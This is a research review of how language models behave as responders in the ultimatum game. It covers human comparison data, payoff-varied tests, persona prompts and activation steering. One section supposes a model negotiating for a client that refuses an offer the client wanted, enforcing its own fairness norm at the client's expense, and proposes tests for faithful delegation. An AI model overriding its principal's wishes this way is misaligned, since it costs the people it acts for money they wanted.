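Developers have replaced all eight of those models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks from the behavioural sciences. The models included Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. In one task, each model read the rules of a game and chose a first move as the responder. The human comparison data came from MobLab, a platform for economic games with players in more than 50 countries. Mei and colleagues had used the same data in 2024 for *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, which compared people with chatbots that are now obsolete.

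Huang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each model's answers were from the human ones. This is the average number of points, on a scale of 0 to 100, that the answers would have to move to match the human distribution. For example, if human minimums averaged 33 and a model always answered 1, the distance would be about 32. In a second task, the models saw how a particular person had played in other games and then predicted that person's move as the responder.

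| Model | Distance, rules only | Distance, after seeing a person's other choices |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4 | 8.9 |

These distances alone don't show whether a model demanded more or less than people do. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have a distance of exactly 32.4 in the first task, which suggests they gave the same answer almost every time. That answer was probably close to zero. If people demanded about a third on average, a model equally far away on the other side would have to demand roughly two thirds, which is much less plausible. If so, several recent models accept nearly anything by default.

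GPT-5.6 Sol was 29 points away from people when it read only the rules (first column), but 3 points away when it had a specific person to predict (second column). It could estimate human thresholds well, so its large distance in the first column isn't due to ignorance of human behaviour. This makes it unlikely that its default answer simply repeats what people usually demand.

Huang and colleagues also asked models to describe the whole distribution of human choices. Averaged over nine roles in different games, GPT-5.6 Sol's description was about 7 points away from the human data, while its own sampled choices were 25 points away. Most of the other general-purpose models showed the same gap. What a model knows about when people reject offers is therefore a poor guide to what it will choose as a responder.

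In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40–50% in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. But most games lasted ten rounds, and both players could see the full history, so an early refusal could be strategic.

The final round could be more useful, because the prompts stated how many rounds there would be. In Affonso's cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Comparing refusals in the same way would show whether a model stops rejecting low offers when no more offers can follow. But a model might refuse the final offer because of earlier rounds, so this comparison couldn't replace a true one-shot test.

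### How far the results agree

Most of the models that stated a threshold set it lower than people typically do. The clearest exceptions, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, were the two smallest models in their experiment. Both may have said "half" because it is a familiar answer to any question about sharing. Two models are too few to link high thresholds to small size, and Gemma-7B, about the same size as Mistral 7B, accepted almost any positive offer in the experiment by Corazzini and colleagues.

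Larger sums lowered the threshold in all five of Gu's chatbots and in three of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested. The threshold barely changed in two of the others, and it rose in Llama 3.3 only when that model faced another AI.

Related models sometimes have very similar thresholds. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained on R1's answers, demanded at least about $23 of $100 when playing for itself against a person. R1 itself demanded at least 22 of 100 points in Li and Shirado's experiment, which used a different prompt. This agreement suggests that at least some thresholds change little when the prompt is reworded and can pass from one model to another through training.

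Other differences between the experiments could easily shift the results. Araujo and Uhlig used dollars, asked for a share between 0 and 1 and made every model give a reason first. Li and Shirado used points, asked for a whole amount and let the models answer freely. Writing a reason is a short form of reasoning, so even the models without explicit reasoning did some in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment.

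Models also change quickly. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while GPT-5.4, a larger and later model, cooperated 48% of the time. These figures come from other games, but they suggest that one model's threshold may not apply to its successor or to a smaller version.

To find out which differences matter, researchers would need to test the same models on both sets of prompts, state clearly how many rounds there are and what the proposer knows, and check each stated minimum against actual offers.

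## What refusing costs an AI, and whether its threshold follows the cost

A person who refuses $2 loses money they could have spent. What an AI loses depends on where the payoff would have gone:

- During training, the payoff may be the reward that the model learns from. Refusing then lowers the reward, and training makes the model less likely to refuse again.
- When a model negotiates for a person, the payoff is that person's money, and the person loses it if the model refuses.
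- In most experiments with language models, the payoff exists only in the prompt. Nobody pays it out, and it has no effect on the model once the conversation ends.

It is unclear whether $2 in a prompt leaves a model better off in any sense. But researchers can change the payoffs and see whether the model's answers change. If a model is equally likely to refuse $2 whether refusing pays nothing or a large sum, there is little reason to call its refusal a sacrifice.

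### People also refuse hypothetical money

Experimenters sometimes ask people to play without payment, which puts them in a position a little like the model's. Gillis and Hettler (2007), in *Hypothetical and Real Incentives in the Ultimatum Game*, had four groups of economics students play ten rounds over $10. One group was paid in cash for one randomly chosen round, and the others played for hypothetical money. Two of the groups had just played a public goods game.

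| Money | Played another game first | Responders | Average offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Yes | 12 | $4.00 | 78% |
| Hypothetical | Yes | 8 | $4.09 | 50% |
| Hypothetical | No | 12 | $2.96 | 58% |
| Hypothetical | No | 10 | $3.05 | 69% |

The two groups that had played another game first are the easiest to compare, because their offers were also similar. Responders refused half of the hypothetical offers and 22% of the real ones. But these groups were very small, and the difference was less clear in the opening round, which is closest to a one-shot game. In that round, responders refused 7 of 8 hypothetical offers and 9 of 12 real ones. Gillis and Hettler conclude that hypothetical incentives do not consistently give the same results as real ones in this game.

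*Economic Games on the Internet* compared a $1 stake with no stake. Thresholds did not differ significantly among responders who answered consistently, but significantly more responders gave inconsistent answers when no money was at stake. Including the inconsistent responders changed the refusal rates for offers of 30% and for all offers above 60%. Payment seems to have made people answer more carefully without changing the lowest offer that a consistent responder would take.

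People also pay attention to the size of a sum they will probably never receive. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth*, gave 524 biology students a questionnaire with sums from about $1 to $10,000, and found that thresholds depended significantly on the sum. The experimenters can hardly have put $10,000 at stake for each student. Several of the language models that Araujo and Uhlig tested also accepted smaller shares of larger sums, so a responder may show this pattern without facing a real loss.

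People may also stay closer to the social norm when the money is hypothetical. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), 1,195 people divided either a real £1 or a hypothetical one. The hypothetical choices clustered more tightly around an equal split, as they did when 308 people played with £5. If responders behave similarly, a threshold stated without payment partly reflects what people think is right.

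People still refuse some offers when the money is hypothetical, so the lack of payment alone doesn't make a model's threshold meaningless. But people answering a hypothetical question can draw on their experience of earning and spending money. A language model has learned about money from text, so it is less clear what its answer represents.

### Refusing with someone else's money

If a model negotiates for a client and refuses an offer of $2 out of $10, the client loses $2 and the proposer loses $8. The model loses nothing, so its refusal isn't evidence that it would give up its own payoff for fairness. The model may have done what the client wanted, if the client would also have turned down $2, but if the client wanted the money, the model has enforced a norm at the client's expense.

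Researchers could separate these cases by telling the model that one client would take any positive amount and that another would rather get nothing than less than $4. A faithful delegate would accept $2 for the first client and refuse it for the second. A model that refuses $2 for both is following some standard of its own. Araujo and Uhlig disagree with Gu about whether models demand more for people than for themselves, but neither experiment told the models how the client felt about low offers.

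Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied how appropriate people find such refusals. Their main experiment on this drew 1,505 participants from a representative US sample. Each participant read about one of three versions of a one-shot, anonymous $10 game. In the first, both players were people. In the second, a language model made the offer for a person, and in the third, a language model decided for a person whether to accept.

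For each whole-dollar offer, participants rated how appropriate it would be to refuse, on a four-point scale that Niszczota and Antoniou coded from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The method, developed by Krupka and Weber, pays participants a bonus if their rating matches the most common one. This rewards them for judging what others consider appropriate, so the ratings measure a shared norm more than a private opinion.

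Niszczota and Antoniou expected people to object more to a refusal by a model than to one by a person, because people tend to see machines as tools and not as moral agents. They also expected people to be more accepting of a refusal when a model had made the offer. In both cases, they predicted the largest differences for low offers. The table gives approximate average ratings, calculated from their regression:

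| Offer | Person refuses a person's offer | Model refuses a person's offer | Person refuses a model's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| $3 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| $5 | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| $8 | −0.56 | −0.54 | −0.41 |
| $10 | −0.58 | −0.59 | −0.41 |

Across all offers, people did not rate refusals by a model significantly differently from refusals by a person (z = −1.37, p = 0.171). They rated the model's refusals of very low offers slightly lower, but none of these differences remained significant after a correction for testing eleven offers.

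People found refusals more appropriate overall when a model made the offer (z = 5.00, p < 0.001), but the difference came from generous offers of $6 or more. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a model giving away too much of its client's money. Even when a model offered $8, though, people on average rated refusing as more inappropriate than appropriate.

A companion experiment with 1,153 people in the UK used the dictator game. Participants rated the equal split most appropriate whether a person or a model chose it. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when a model chose them, and the difference was larger for splits that favoured the model's client. People thus seem more critical of a model that keeps too much than of one that refuses too few offers.

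Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to models enforcing fairness. This is plausible, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the ratings are equal. The participants were also bystanders, and someone who thinks it's acceptable for a model to refuse $2 in a story might still be annoyed when their own assistant turns down $2 on their behalf.

People rate refusing $2 as somewhat appropriate and refusing $5 as inappropriate, regardless of who refuses. A model that had learned this norm and applied it when acting for a client would show a human-like threshold without giving up anything itself.

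### Paying the responder to refuse

A direct way to test whether a threshold depends on the cost of refusing is to change the outside option, which is what the responder gets by refusing. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve language models in a game over 100 points. A responder that refused got nothing in the standard version and a fixed 40 points in the altered version.

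At first, each model made the offers as well as answering them. This worked badly because only offers between 30 and 40 points distinguish a responder that repeats the usual human pattern from one that wants points. The first refuses only offers below about 30, while the second refuses everything below 40. Seven of the nine models in this first design never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each offer.

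A payoff-maximising responder accepts every offer on this schedule in the standard version. In the altered version, where refusing yields 40 points, it refuses offers up to 37, is indifferent at 40, and accepts 45 and 50. Refusing 37 gains the responder 3 points, so it is not a costly rejection. Only refusals of 45 or 50 would be costly here.

The prediction for a Fehr–Schmidt responder also depends on what the proposer receives after a refusal. The article specifies the responder's 40 points but not the proposer's payoff. If the proposer gets nothing, refusing leaves the responder 40 points ahead. With envy parameter α and a weight β on being ahead, refusing is worth 40 − 40β. Accepting an offer of x points, up to 50, is worth x − α(100 − 2x). The responder accepts if

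x − α(100 − 2x) ≥ 40 − 40β

which gives a threshold of

x* = (40 − 40β + 100α) / (1 + 2α)

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, refusing is worth 20 to the responder. An offer of 33 is worth 33 − 0.5 × 34 = 16, so the responder refuses it. An offer of 37 is worth 37 − 0.5 × 26 = 24, so the responder accepts it, although refusing would have given it 3 more points.

If the proposer also gets 40 after a refusal, there is no inequality and refusing is worth 40. If the proposer gets the remaining 60, refusing has exactly the same result as accepting an offer of 40, so every Fehr–Schmidt responder has a threshold of 40. The table shows the thresholds for four responders:

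| Responder | Refusal pays 0 to both | Refusal pays 40, proposer gets 0 | Refusal pays 40, proposer gets 40 | Refusal pays 40, proposer gets 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximising | Any positive offer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| α = 0, β = 0.2 | Any positive offer | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0 | 25 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

A responder that cares about inequality may switch from rejecting to accepting at an offer below, at or above 40 points. Bin Tareaf treats 40 as the threshold the incentive requires, which is correct only for a responder that cares only about points. The benchmark's human figures come from published experiments on the standard game, so they can't show where people would switch if refusing earned them 40 points.

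### What the twelve models did

Bin Tareaf's results divide the models into six groups. The article names the models in every group except the one whose thresholds did not move. The three remaining models must belong to that group.

| Change when refusing pays 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Switches between 37 and 40 | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rises | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold falls | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
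| Threshold does not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Threshold appears, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| No threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

R1-Distill, a small distilled model and the only reasoning model in the experiment, refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Its answers fit both a payoff-maximising responder and several Fehr–Schmidt responders, including any whose refusal would leave the proposer with 60. The standard version would help tell these apart, because there a payoff-maximising responder accepts 10 points and a responder with α = 0.5 refuses them.

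Bin Tareaf describes Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B as moving their thresholds only part of the way. For Qwen3-14B, inequality aversion could explain this. With α = 0.5, β = 0.5 and a proposer who gets nothing after a refusal, the predicted threshold rises from 25 to 35, close to the observed rise from 25 to 33. The match is weak evidence, because two free parameters can easily fit two thresholds.

The label is also odd for Qwen2.5-7B. Accepting and refusing pay the same at an offer of 40, so a model that switched cleanly from refusing to accepting at 40 would maximise its payoff whichever answer it gave there. Unless Qwen2.5-7B's answers were erratic around 40, it should be grouped with R1-Distill.

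Qwen3-32B looks like the best example of a memorised boundary. It had no threshold in the standard version, but when refusing earned it 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than refusing. Bin Tareaf notes that 30 is close to the usual human threshold of about a third.

The pattern could also come from a responder with no envy and a slight dislike of being ahead, if "no threshold" means that the model accepted everything in the standard version. With α = 0 and β = 0.2, such a responder accepts any positive offer when refusing pays nothing. When refusing pays it 40 and leaves the proposer with nothing, it switches from refusing to accepting at 32. It accepts 33 because refusing would gain it 7 points and the proposer would lose 67. Memorisation also doesn't explain why a fact about the standard game would affect only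 the altered one. Stating and varying the proposer's payoff would help decide between these explanations.

Qwen2.5-14B became more willing to accept low offers when refusing them paid more, which is hard to reconcile with any sensible preference. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the fall in its threshold from 33 to 10 would require an implausible β of more than 1.

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions. Bin Tareaf writes that it took 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in every game, but this can be true only of the games where the offer was 10 points. Over the whole schedule of offers, always accepting earns an average of 9.4 points less per game than making the best choice. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B refused almost every offer in the standard version, including offers of half the sum. Their thresholds "did not move" mainly because they were already refusing nearly everything.

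Bin Tareaf also calculated how often each model's choices matched the altered payoffs. R1-Distill scored 98%, and the median was 61%. A model that always refused would score 67%, because six of the nine offers are below 40. A model that refused offers up to 30 and accepted the rest, like a typical human responder in the standard game, would score 78%, which is above Bin Tareaf's 70% minimum for "follows payoffs". Bin Tareaf warns about this problem and relies on the thresholds instead of the scores.

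### Three explanations for a human-looking threshold

Suppose a model refuses 25 points out of 100 and accepts 30. It may have a preference about the outcome, it may be repeating a finding about people, or it may be responding to the wording with little regard for the payoffs. The explanations predict different answers in other situations:

| Change to the game | Preference about outcomes | Memorised finding | Insensitive to payoffs |
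|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing starts to pay | Threshold moves by a predictable amount | Stays near 30% | Does not move, or moves erratically |
| New story, same payoffs | Stays the same | May disappear if the game is hard to recognise | May change with the wording |
| Prompt describes people with a different threshold | Stays the same | May follow the description | May change with the wording |

A model that draws on memorised text won't necessarily reject offers at the same threshold as people. In the theoretical paper *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that language models solve familiar games by retrieving worked solutions from their training text. According to Teo, people depart from these solutions because of limits on what they can compute, and models bypass those limits. In the ultimatum game, this implies that a model should accept any positive offer.

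But the same textbooks usually add that people refuse low offers, so a model could retrieve either answer. Memorisation can therefore explain a threshold of 0% or 30%, and it predicts very little without an account of which answer a given prompt will elicit. Teo's account of human refusals is also doubtful, since careful reasoners tend to refuse very low offers too.

Teo proposes rewriting the game in at least five equivalent ways. People's departures from the textbook solution should stay stable, while memorised answers should vary with the wording. A model whose threshold changed with each paraphrase would be a poor candidate for having a preference. A stable threshold would be less informative, because a model could recognise the game in every version and give the same memorised answer. Teo therefore also recommends using new games, and searching public training datasets beforehand to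 check that the games aren't already in them.

Bin Tareaf asked the models, outside the experiment, whether they recognised each game from its instructions. Their answers did not predict their behaviour. This counts against the simplest memorisation explanation, in which a model identifies the game and recalls the result. A model might still reproduce a familiar pattern without being able to name its source.

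A researcher could test imitation more directly by giving a model an invented finding about people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) did this with two made-up currencies, Tenits and Tanas, of equal objective value. The prompt said that people preferred one of them, and the experiment tested whether GPT-4o and a Qwen model would adopt that preference and keep it when it lowered their expected value. Each model completed 100 sessions with Tenits as the preferred currency and 100 with Tanas.

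In the ultimatum version, the prompt would describe a fictional country where responders refuse anything under 45%, or one where they accept 5%, and ask the model for its own decision. If the model's threshold followed the description even when this lost it points, it would probably be imitating the responders described. The prompt would have to make clear that the other player is not from that country, since otherwise the model could have a good reason to change its answer to suit local habits.

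To test whether points affect the model's choices at all, a researcher could remove the other player and ask the model to choose between 10 points and 40. If Qwen3-8B chose 40, its acceptance of 10 in the game would suggest that it had ignored the altered rule or followed a habit of accepting. If it chose at random, its decisions in the game would reveal little about its preferences.

### What a moving threshold can show

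Bin Tareaf argues that a model shows evidence of something like a preference over outcomes only if it has a threshold that moves with the incentive, and that one model in twelve meets this standard. The standard helps rule out fixed answers, but it can't identify a fairness preference, because a payoff-maximising responder would also meet it. R1-Distill could have met it just by comparing 40 with 37, without regard to how the proposer behaved.

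Two versions of the game are also too few to separate preferences from mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 random scenarios for each of several other games, varying features such as the initial inequality, the monetary returns and the partner's behaviour. In some scenarios, different preferences favoured different actions. The prompt disclosed the fixed rules that partners followed, so the models did not have to guess what the partner would do.

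In the ultimatum game, an experimenter could vary the outside option in small steps and pay both players the same amount, r points, after a refusal. For r up to 50, a Fehr–Schmidt responder would then have a threshold of

x* = (r + 100α) / (1 + 2α)

| Both players get after a refusal | Payoff-maximising | α = 0.5 | Memorised boundary at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any positive offer | 25 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
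| 40 | 40 | 45 | 30 |

For the payoff-maximising responder, the threshold rises by one point for each point the responder receives for refusing. With α = 0.5, it rises by half a point. The threshold at r = 0 determines α and so predicts how fast the threshold should rise. A model that merely repeated a human figure would be unlikely to match both the starting threshold and the rate. Testing this would require offers closer together than Bin Tareaf's, especially between 40 and 50, where the responder still loses points by refusing.

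Even a perfect fit to the Fehr–Schmidt formula would leave doubt, because the formula is in the economics literature and a capable reasoning model could calculate the answers from it. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the Qwen3 models had their optional reasoning mode switched off. Rerunning the Qwen3 models with reasoning on would show whether reasoning accounts for R1-Distill's result, which so far comes from a single model.

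## How personas, emotions, language and internal steering change rejection

A persona prompt gives a language model a character to play. If the offer and the payoffs stay the same, any systematic change in the answers comes from the description of the character. A model that refuses €8 when playing a fair person and accepts it when playing a ruthless one may have no threshold of its own. The change in answers doesn't establish this, however, because a human actor who has preferences would also answer differently when playing a miser.

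### Five degrees of selfishness and one offer

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave personas to 17 open models small enough to run on local hardware. As responders, the models always faced the same one-shot offer of €8 out of €40.

The characters differed in the Dark Factor of Personality (D), psychologists' term for a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others. At level 1, the character rarely harms anyone and puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain. At level 3, it balances its own interests with other people's. At level 5, it pursues its own interests ruthlessly and may enjoy the suffering of others.

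Each model answered 1,000 times per level at each of two temperatures, and the same number of times without a character. The table shows how often the models accepted. Five models always accepted, at every level, so the last column gives the average for the other twelve, calculated from the overall rates.

| Level of D | All 17 models | The 12 models that sometimes refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least selfish) | 68.9% | 56% |
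| 2 | About 78% | 69% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 88% |
| 4 | 85.9% | 80% |
| 5 (most selfish) | 75.4% | 65% |

The rate for level 2 can be calculated from the other four rates and the average across all levels, 80.0%. An earlier version, *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025), gives an average of 80.4%, apparently because it includes the runs without a character. If so, the models accepted about 82% of the time in those runs.

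The same models changed much more as proposers. They could offer either half or €8, and the share of equal offers fell from 91% at level 1 to 17% at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that personality prompts change what models offer but not how they respond to offers.

### Whether selfish people accept more

The human figures come from Hilbig and Thielmann (2025), *Toward a (more) parsimonious account of the link between ‘dark’ personality*. Both versions of the paper by Ferraz and colleagues are inconsistent about these figures. People with high D accept unfair offers more readily in some passages and refuse them more often in others.

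Hilbig and Thielmann's data show that people with high D rejected offers more often. The confusion about this may come from the coding, which counts acceptance as the prosocial choice. Each additional standard deviation of D multiplied the odds of acceptance by 0.40, which would lower an 81% chance of accepting to about 63%.

D includes both wanting more for oneself, which favours taking the €8, and a readiness to hurt others, which favours refusing. Hilbig and Thielmann suggest that these opposing effects explain why earlier research found no consistent link between dark traits and refusals. In their own data, the readiness to hurt others seems to have had the stronger effect.

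In a separate group of participants, people with high D also made fewer equal offers. The people most likely to refuse an unfair offer therefore resemble those most likely to make one. This makes a general commitment to fairness an unlikely explanation for many of these refusals, and spite or a wish to retaliate fits better.

Hilbig and Thielmann's participants were unpaid volunteers who had come to a website for a free personality assessment, and the €40 was imaginary. Of the 2,087 responders, 81.0% accepted, which is unusually high for an offer of 20%. *Proposal Allocation Ratio as a Moderator of Interpersonal Responsibility Effects* puts such an offer at the lower edge of the range where people differ most. In Buskens and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of responders accepted an 80:20 split.

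Hypothetical money doesn't obviously explain the high rate, since Gillis and Hettler found more refusals without payment.

The close match between 80% for models and 81% for people is largely a coincidence. When Ferraz and colleagues sorted people into five bands of D, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest band to the highest. At the rate Hilbig and Thielmann found, a fall that large requires a gap of more than four standard deviations in D, so very few people can have been in the highest band. The model runs were split evenly across the five levels.

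### What the average hides

The models' acceptance rate rose up to level 3 and then fell. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models resist extremely selfish roles. A simpler possible explanation is that the models took each character description literally. A fair character may refuse €8 on principle, while a moderately selfish one has good reason to take it. The level 5 character may enjoy other people's suffering, so it might refuse because that would cost the proposer €32.

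Ferraz and colleagues also argue that personality matters less when the payoffs are explicit, as they are for a responder choosing between €8 and nothing. But human responders faced the same payoffs, and D predicted their answers more strongly than it predicted human proposers' offers.

The average also combines models that reacted in opposite ways. Acceptance ranged from 19.6% for an uncensored version of Llama 2 to 100% for the five that never refused. At level 1, five models refused more than half the time. Like people, Qwen 2.5 accepted less often as D rose, and it refused most offers from level 4 onward.

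Ferraz and colleagues estimate that the level of D alone explains 4% of the variation in responders' answers, the choice of model explains 42%, and differences in how the models reacted to D explain another 26%. The characters therefore changed responders' decisions, but the changes partly cancelled out across models.

Because the experiment tested only one offer, it could also have missed changes in the five models that always accepted. If a character raised a model's threshold from 2% to 18% of the sum, the model would still have accepted €8, which is 20%, and its results would look the same as those of a model whose character had no effect.

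The responders never received an equal offer either, so they may have refused for reasons other than unfairness. Testing a range of offers at each level of D would resolve both problems.

A smaller test covered two commercial models, with 200 runs per model in each role. GPT-5.1 accepted every offer. GPT-4.1 switched abruptly between accepting and refusing, and tended to accept less at higher levels of D. Here too, the effect of a character depended on the model.

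### Descriptions that contain the answer

Ferraz and colleagues then gave five of the models more explicit characters. The level 1 character felt compelled to respond to unfair treatment, even at a cost. The level 5 character saw no value in costly punishment and considered €8 objectively better than nothing. All the responders also read that this was their only chance to punish the proposer's greed.

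The explicit descriptions moved the average correlation between D and acceptance across the five models from −0.29 to +0.46. A correlation of −1 would mean that acceptance fell perfectly in step with D, and +1 that it rose perfectly in step. Ferraz and colleagues report −0.31 for people, so the original descriptions had brought the models close to the human pattern, and the explicit ones reversed it.

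The test by Ferraz and colleagues shows that a prompt can change a responder's decision, but it gives little evidence for the general trade-off they see between making models sensitive to personality and making them behave like people. They wrote their explicit descriptions on the assumption that selfish people accept and fair people refuse, the opposite of what Hilbig and Thielmann found, and the models followed those descriptions.

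### Why a model's reasons may change when its choice does not

The models' written justifications changed more regularly than their decisions. From level 1 to level 5, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and "cooperation" fell from 62% to 0.2%, while "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Ferraz and colleagues report this shift in both roles. They conclude that the models process the personality and reason accordingly, but something from training constrains their decisions.

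The evidence for this is weak. Models had to give their decision before their justification, so for those that did no separate reasoning, the written reasons could not have influenced the choice. The words could also come straight from the prompt. The level 1 description contains "fairness", "cooperation" and "gain", while the level 5 description contains only the last of these. A model could repeat these words to justify a decision it had made on other grounds.

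An experimenter could test whether the model's written reasons affect its decision by having it write them before deciding, then replacing them with reasons written for a different character. If the decision changed to match the new reasons, the reasons would be part of what produces it, but if it stayed the same, they would probably have little effect.

### Greedy and fair characters in games with several rounds

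In other persona experiments, the game continued after a refusal. In *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior*, Sreedhar and Chilton (2024) used now-obsolete OpenAI models to simulate greedy and fair characters playing five rounds over $1. In one design, a single model wrote the strategies and moves of both players. In the other, two GPT-4 agents played each other without knowing each other's personality.

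The separate agents behaved consistently with human experiments in 88% of 40 simulations, compared with 50% for the single model. Most of the single model's failures came from the strategies it wrote. A player departed from its strategy during the game in only one of the single model's 40 simulations.

Sreedhar and Chilton note that refusing a low offer to get a better one later is a sensible strategy in such a game. Their prompts also named the ultimatum game without explaining its rules, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about it in training.

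*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of repeated game, in which two models had up to five rounds to agree on a single division of $10 and got nothing if they failed. Each model was greedy, fair or selfless, which gave nine pairings. Yadav and colleagues ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

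Two fair players always reached an agreement, and two greedy players did so in 93.7% of games. Greedy proposers ended up with 60–64% of the money on average, leaving responders with 36–40%. Yadav and colleagues had expected a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%. They suggest that training for cooperative behaviour makes extreme characters more moderate, but they did not compare the models with versions without it.

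The expected 60% is questionable because a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer in the last round, and it may be sensible to settle for 40% before then. In Ferraz and colleagues' explicit descriptions, selfishness meant accepting whatever was offered. The same trait can therefore imply a threshold near zero or above half, depending on whether the designer imagines a practical person or a tough negotiator. A change in threshold may show only which of these the model inferred.

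Yadav and colleagues expected selfless responders to accept offers of no more than 40% and refuse fair or generous ones. With several rounds to play, refusing gives the proposer a chance to keep more. In a one-shot game, refusing would leave the proposer with nothing, so a selfless player should accept.

Yadav and colleagues also asked models to reason about their own or the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions. In their main analysis, this brought some decisions closer to the expected behaviour. When they accounted for decisions within a game being related, most effects of the reasoning method disappeared, but the effects of the assigned character largely remained.

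As in Affonso's games, a refusal in the final round may be a reaction to earlier rounds, and here a game reaches the final round only after four refusals. A cleaner design would give the same greedy, fair and selfless characters a single offer and tell them the game ends after it.

### Emotions and the language of the prompt

Some of the explicit characters in the experiment by Ferraz and colleagues are described as having feelings. At level 2, for example, the character feels that accepting a bad deal is like letting the other person win. The same character also values fairness and approves of punishment, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the emotion.

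To isolate the effect of emotion, an experimenter could give the model a sad story unrelated to the offer, such as one about a cancelled holiday, and compare its responses with those after a neutral story of the same length. The test should include equal and generous offers as well as unfair ones. If the sad story increased refusals of every offer, it might just have made negative answers more likely. If it increased refusals of only unfair offers, it would have changed how the model responds to unfairness, although the model could still be imitating a sad person.

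In people, the effect of an emotional situation depends on personality. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of human research, describes an experiment in which highly extraverted people were more likely to accept unfair offers from a proposer with an angry expression, and highly neurotic people were less likely to. An AI responder that always rejected more offers when the prompt mentioned anger would therefore not match people very well.

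The language of the prompt raises a similar problem. Hilbig and Thielmann tested people in German, while the prompts that Ferraz and colleagues published are in English. Ferraz and colleagues acknowledge that the models were also trained mostly on English text, and call for comparisons across cultures.

If a model's rejection threshold changes when the prompt is translated, there are at least two possible explanations. The model might treat the language as a clue to where the players live and imitate people there, or the translation might have changed the meaning of a word such as "offer" or "reject". Stating the players' country in every version would help control for the first, and having a second translator translate the prompt back into the original language would help detect the second. The test also needs a one-shot game, so that the model can't reject an offer as a bargaining move.

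### Changing the model's internal activity

Experimenters can also change a language model's internal calculations instead of the prompt. As the model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use to work out the next word. Activation steering means altering these numbers while the model is running.

A common way to do this starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as fair and selfish characters. The experimenter records the activations at a chosen layer, averages them for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, v, which represents the difference between the two sets. While the model reads an ordinary ultimatum game, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to its activations:

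h′ = h + c × v

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the altered one, and c sets the strength and direction of the change. Setting c to 0 leaves the model unchanged. A positive c moves its activations towards those recorded for fair characters, and a negative c moves them towards those recorded for selfish characters.

Suppose a model accepts €8 out of €40 in 80% of runs when c = 0, 50% when c = 2 and 20% when c = 4, and accepts €20 every time. The vector would then affect its answers to unfair offers specifically. If acceptance of €20 fell by as much, the vector might only be making the word "reject" more likely. The experimenter could also check for this by asking the model to answer "A" or "B" and swapping their meanings between runs. A very large c can also disrupt the model's text, so the experimenter should confirm that the model still states the payoffs correctly.

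Steering avoids one weakness of persona prompts, because it gives the model no instruction to obey. But adding activity inside the model shows only that an outside change can alter its decision. To learn about the model's usual behaviour, an experimenter would have to suppress activity instead. If a model normally refuses €8 but accepts it when activity associated with fairness is suppressed, and its other answers stay the same, its refusals probably depended on that activity. Even then, the activity could represent a norm the model has learned about people rather than a preference of its own.

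### No stable preference, or a default that gives way

These results could mean that a language model has learned how various kinds of people talk and act, and that each prompt selects one of them, so the model has no preference of its own about unfair offers. They could also mean that a model has a default way of responding, which instructions can override.

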